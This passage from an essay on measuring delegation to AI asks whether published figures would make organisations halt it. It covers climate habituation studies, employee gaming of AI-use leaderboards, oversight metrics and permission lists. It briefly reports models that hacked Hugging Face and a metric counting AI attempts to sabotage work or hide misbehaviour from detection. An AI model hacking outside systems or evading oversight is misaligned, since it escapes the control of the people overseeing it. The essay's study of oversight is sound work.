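where the weights add up to 1 and the years from two to four ago count most. Suppose that the temperature rises steadily by *r* a year, and that the weighted average lag is *L* years. Then T(*y*) − B(*y*) = *rL*, which never grows. With a rise of 0.05 °C a year and an average lag of four years, each year is only 0.2 °C warmer than people expect, even after fifty years have brought 2.5 °C of warming. In the researchers' simulations of a high-emissions century, about a quarter of years were cooler than people would expect.

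The same arithmetic would apply to the benefits office if its officials got used to delegation in this way. If AI's share of claims rose by 2 points a year, it would always be 8 points above what they were used to, even when it was 40 points above where it started. A published series helps because anyone can compare the latest figure with the first. The objector can fairly point out that the people in this study relied on experience and memory, which a record is supposed to replace.

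People can notice the weather without posting about it, and Moore and colleagues say more work is needed on how their findings relate to people's beliefs and support for climate policy. They also suspect that storms, floods and wildfires are harder to get used to than average temperatures.

### A curve or a frozen lake

The form in which people see a record may matter too. Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, told 799 people about an invented town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Half saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw a graph that showed only whether the lake froze each year. The researchers paired the graphs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

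People rated how much climate change had affected the town on a scale from 1 to 10. Those who saw the lake graph gave 7.5 on average, and those who saw the temperature graph gave 6.6. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), the version published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, reports a difference of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time. The result held when the researchers added a trendline to the temperature graph. In a test with 247 participants and records from five real lakes, the averages were 7.76 for the lake graph and 6.71 for the temperature graph.

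Another experiment, with 398 people, suggests one reason. The data changed at a steady rate, but 73% of those who saw a graph of lake freezing thought it contained a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw a graph of temperatures. People who perceived a shift also rated the impact of climate change higher. A statistical model that looked for sudden shifts tended to make the same mistake, because it could treat a gradual rise in temperature as ordinary variation but couldn't do the same for a lake that froze less and less often.

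A benefits office could try something similar by switching its system off for one day a year and recording whether the staff cleared that day's claims. A change from yes to no after several years would probably worry people more than a share that rose from 41% to 46%, although nobody has tested this for delegation.

But the objector wants figures that let people find the step at which control is lost, and the lake graphs led most people to see a step that wasn't there. Such graphs may raise concern but be a poor way to find its cause. A yes/no series also needs a cut-off, and while a lake has a natural one, somebody would have to choose one for "AI makes most of the decisions".

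The participants also did nothing except answer questions. They saw eighty years of data in about two minutes, whereas officials would get one new figure a year. Liu and colleagues call for research on both points. They advise defining a clear threshold for unacceptable conditions instead of warning people that the water is getting warmer.

### Where delegation differs from the weather

AI's share of some work is rising much faster than temperatures are. Claude went from leading under 1% of Anthropic's research work to leading 26% in six months. If the company's staff got used to this as slowly as Americans get used to changes in the weather, they would still be comparing it with a time when Claude led almost nothing, and shifting expectations would do little to weaken the objection. But people may get used to a useful tool in weeks, and nobody seems to have measured how long it takes.

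Unusual heat kept making people unhappy, which at least gave politicians a complaint to respond to. But delegation is useful, so it often pleases people at every step, as it pleased the users who gave a thumbs up to conversations that might disempower them.

A single office can stop delegating more easily than countries can stop emitting, though. Most of the benefit of one country's emissions cuts goes to others, whereas a ministry that keeps clerks who can process claims by hand benefits itself when the system fails. So the climate record is weak evidence about organisations that would suffer from their own loss of control. It is better evidence about competing firms, because each gains by delegating more while everybody is harmed by the loss of human influence.

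### When the share becomes a target

Many managers want measures of AI use to rise, whereas nobody wants more carbon dioxide for its own sake. People Matters, citing internal documents that Business Insider reviewed, reports that Meta expected 65% of engineers in the division behind Facebook, WhatsApp and Messenger to write more than 75% of their code with AI in the first half of 2026. Another division aimed for 50% to 80% AI-assisted code. The Week's *How aggressive is Mark Zuckerberg's AI-native push for Meta* (2026) adds that Meta said it was not tracking the second goal with metrics, and that some company-wide goals concerned tool adoption, not the share of code.

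Even with these qualifications, the targets gave an engineer at Meta whose share stood at 60% a reason to delegate more. The objector expects the opposite, that people who see a rising share will consider stopping.

Targets can also spoil the measurement. Goodhart's law is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Suppose an engineer writes 200 lines a day and AI writes another 100, so AI's share is 33%. Her manager wants 75%. She can hand over 125 of her own lines, or keep writing all 200 and ask AI for another 500 lines of tests that nobody needs. Both bring the share to 75%, but she delegates her own work only in the first case.

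Something like the second happened at Amazon. Roytburg (2026) describes in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* how employees reportedly ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard of AI use. The leaderboard counted tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Amazon told staff that the counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several feared that managers were watching anyway. 404 Media reported in *Amazon Shuts Down Internal AI Leaderboard After Employees Cheated* that one employee admitted to cheating after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough.

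At Meta, an employee built a similar leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" for about 85,000 workers. It showed more than 60 trillion tokens used in 30 days, or about 700 million per worker. Nobody could tell from such a total how much work people had handed over to AI.

A limit would create the opposite temptation. If a law capped AI's share of rejections at 50%, the retailer could comply by counting its manager's four-second confirmations as human decisions. So the objector can't assume that a metric that works well when nobody depends on it will still work once it has consequences.

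Publicity has a similar but milder effect. Google and Anthropic sell AI that writes code, so reporting that it writes a high share of their own code also advertises their products. Such a figure can also serve as a warning. The Next Web reports that Anthropic published its figure of over 80% together with a call for a way to slow or pause AI development.

### What has made people stop

As of early October 2026, there seems to be no clear case in which publishing the share of work delegated to AI led a company or government to halt or reverse the delegation. In the closest cases, the halt or reversal had other causes.

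Amazon and Meta both took down their leaderboards. Amazon said its leaderboard had succeeded in encouraging people to use AI, but employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. According to LeadDev, Amazon's leaders warned staff not to use AI just for the sake of it, and Meta worried about rewarding token use over useful results. There is no sign that either company meant to stop delegating to AI, and Meta's chief technology officer had said "Keep doing it. No limit" about one engineer's heavy spending on tokens.

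Meta did reverse one plan. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI* quotes a Reuters report that in May 2026, hours before laying off 10% of its employees, the company called off planning for another round of cuts in November. Employees were already in open revolt because they believed that Meta's AI projects were partly meant to replace them. They based this belief on what was happening around them, and a published share doesn't appear to have played a part.

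OpenAI paused some training of its models after it found that they had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ghaffary also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown on a Saturday in September, and that the company published the 26% figure the following Thursday. The published figure can't have prompted his call, though he may well have known the trend before he wrote. President Trump had already dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

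These cases fit Moore and colleagues' suspicion about storms and floods. A hack or a round of layoffs happens on a particular day and has victims, as a flood does, while a share that rises by four points a month has no single date and no victims. This suggests that published figures may not be enough to make people stop, especially if the loss of control never produces an incident.

Measurement does stop things when people have decided in advance what to do about a given reading. At Anthropic, software checks what AI agents are about to do and can block it. Mint reports that the software analysed more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. No manager had to decide whether each one was worth stopping. However, the software limits only what the agents do, not how much work people give them.

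### Figures that somebody has to act on

The best case for measurement therefore depends on choosing other figures than the share and connecting them to decisions. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for AI research. Several concern what they call the oversight gap, which is the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. These are four of them:

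| Metric | What a company records | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI proposed the options, for example, or made recommendations that people adopted almost unchanged | Staff may play down AI's part |
| Oversight effectiveness | The proportion of AI's work with defects, by how closely people reviewed it | Companies may define "defect" and "review" differently |
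| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to sabotage work or hide misbehaviour | Systems may evade detection, so the count may be too low |
| Permission lists | Which actions AI may take, and with what human approval | Someone has to keep the list current across all teams |

The second metric can reveal a loss of oversight that AI's share of the work would not. Suppose AI makes 1,000 changes to a company's code every month. Defects turn up in 2% of the changes that people review closely and 5% of those they only glance at. In January people review 600 closely, and 32 of the 1,000 changes have defects. In June they review only 200 closely, and 44 have defects. AI's share of the code could be 80% in both months. Because the company tracks the defect rate separately for each kind of review, it can see that the AI is no worse than before and that defects rose because its staff reviewed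 fewer changes closely.

Permission lists come closest to what the objector wants. Someone has to change the list before AI may do something new without approval, such as launching a training run, so there is a moment at which a person can refuse and a dated record of who agreed. Directors who must approve changes to the list hear about them beforehand, unlike directors who only read the share of work delegated to AI. But they may still find each change too small to refuse, and staff may become careless about the approvals they are supposed to give.

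Chan and colleagues don't rely on any one of these figures. They would worry most if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while its work contained more defects. They want governments to set up confidential reporting, perhaps with totals for the whole industry, because companies will not want to publish how they make major decisions. Confidential reporting would protect trade secrets, but citizens who saw only an industry total could not tell which decisions each company had handed to AI. CSET also favours better indicators, but warns that new evidence would still be hard to interpret.

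Moon and Boudreaux go further and propose that policymakers consider a minimum number of people in decisive coalitions for areas such as democratic government, military force and critical infrastructure. The minimum would depend on how much legitimacy the decisions need and how easily people could reverse them. On a five-member board that decides by majority, a minimum of three human directors would ensure that people could still decide any question. The board wouldn't have to ask each time whether to add one more AI director, just as a self-torturer who has resolved to stop at 10 doesn't weigh the eleventh turn.

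Someone has to enforce such a limit, because there is still something to gain from the next step when the board reaches the limit. It also fails if the three people always do what an assistant suggests. Moon and Boudreaux's tests of whether an organisation could restore human decision-making would help with this, since a board that had forgotten how to run the company would fail them whatever its size.

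### Figures for rivals

Competition remains the hardest problem. Anthropic argues that one company pausing would only change who leads, and it wants a verifiable way for several companies in several countries to slow down together. It also wants other AI companies to regularly publish similar figures. Campbell reports that Anthropic thinks any leading developer could reproduce the index with its own data and have a third party validate it. According to IT之家, a coordinated slowdown would be expected to change the numbers.

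A firm might agree to refuse a profitable step if it could see from published figures that its rivals were refusing too. This is a different use of the figures from the one the objector has in mind. They would have to be good enough for a company to catch a competitor breaking its promise, but they would not have to make any step look alarming.

Anthropic's index is not yet good enough to enforce a limit on AI-led research, because there is no standard method and Claude rates Claude's work. Suppose companies agreed to let AI lead no more than 30% of their research. A company at 35% could ask its engineers to give more detailed instructions, and its raters could then move some tasks from "leads" to "collaborates" without slowing its research. Outside evaluators would have to look at the work itself to decide whether the engineers had taken back any decisions from the AI.
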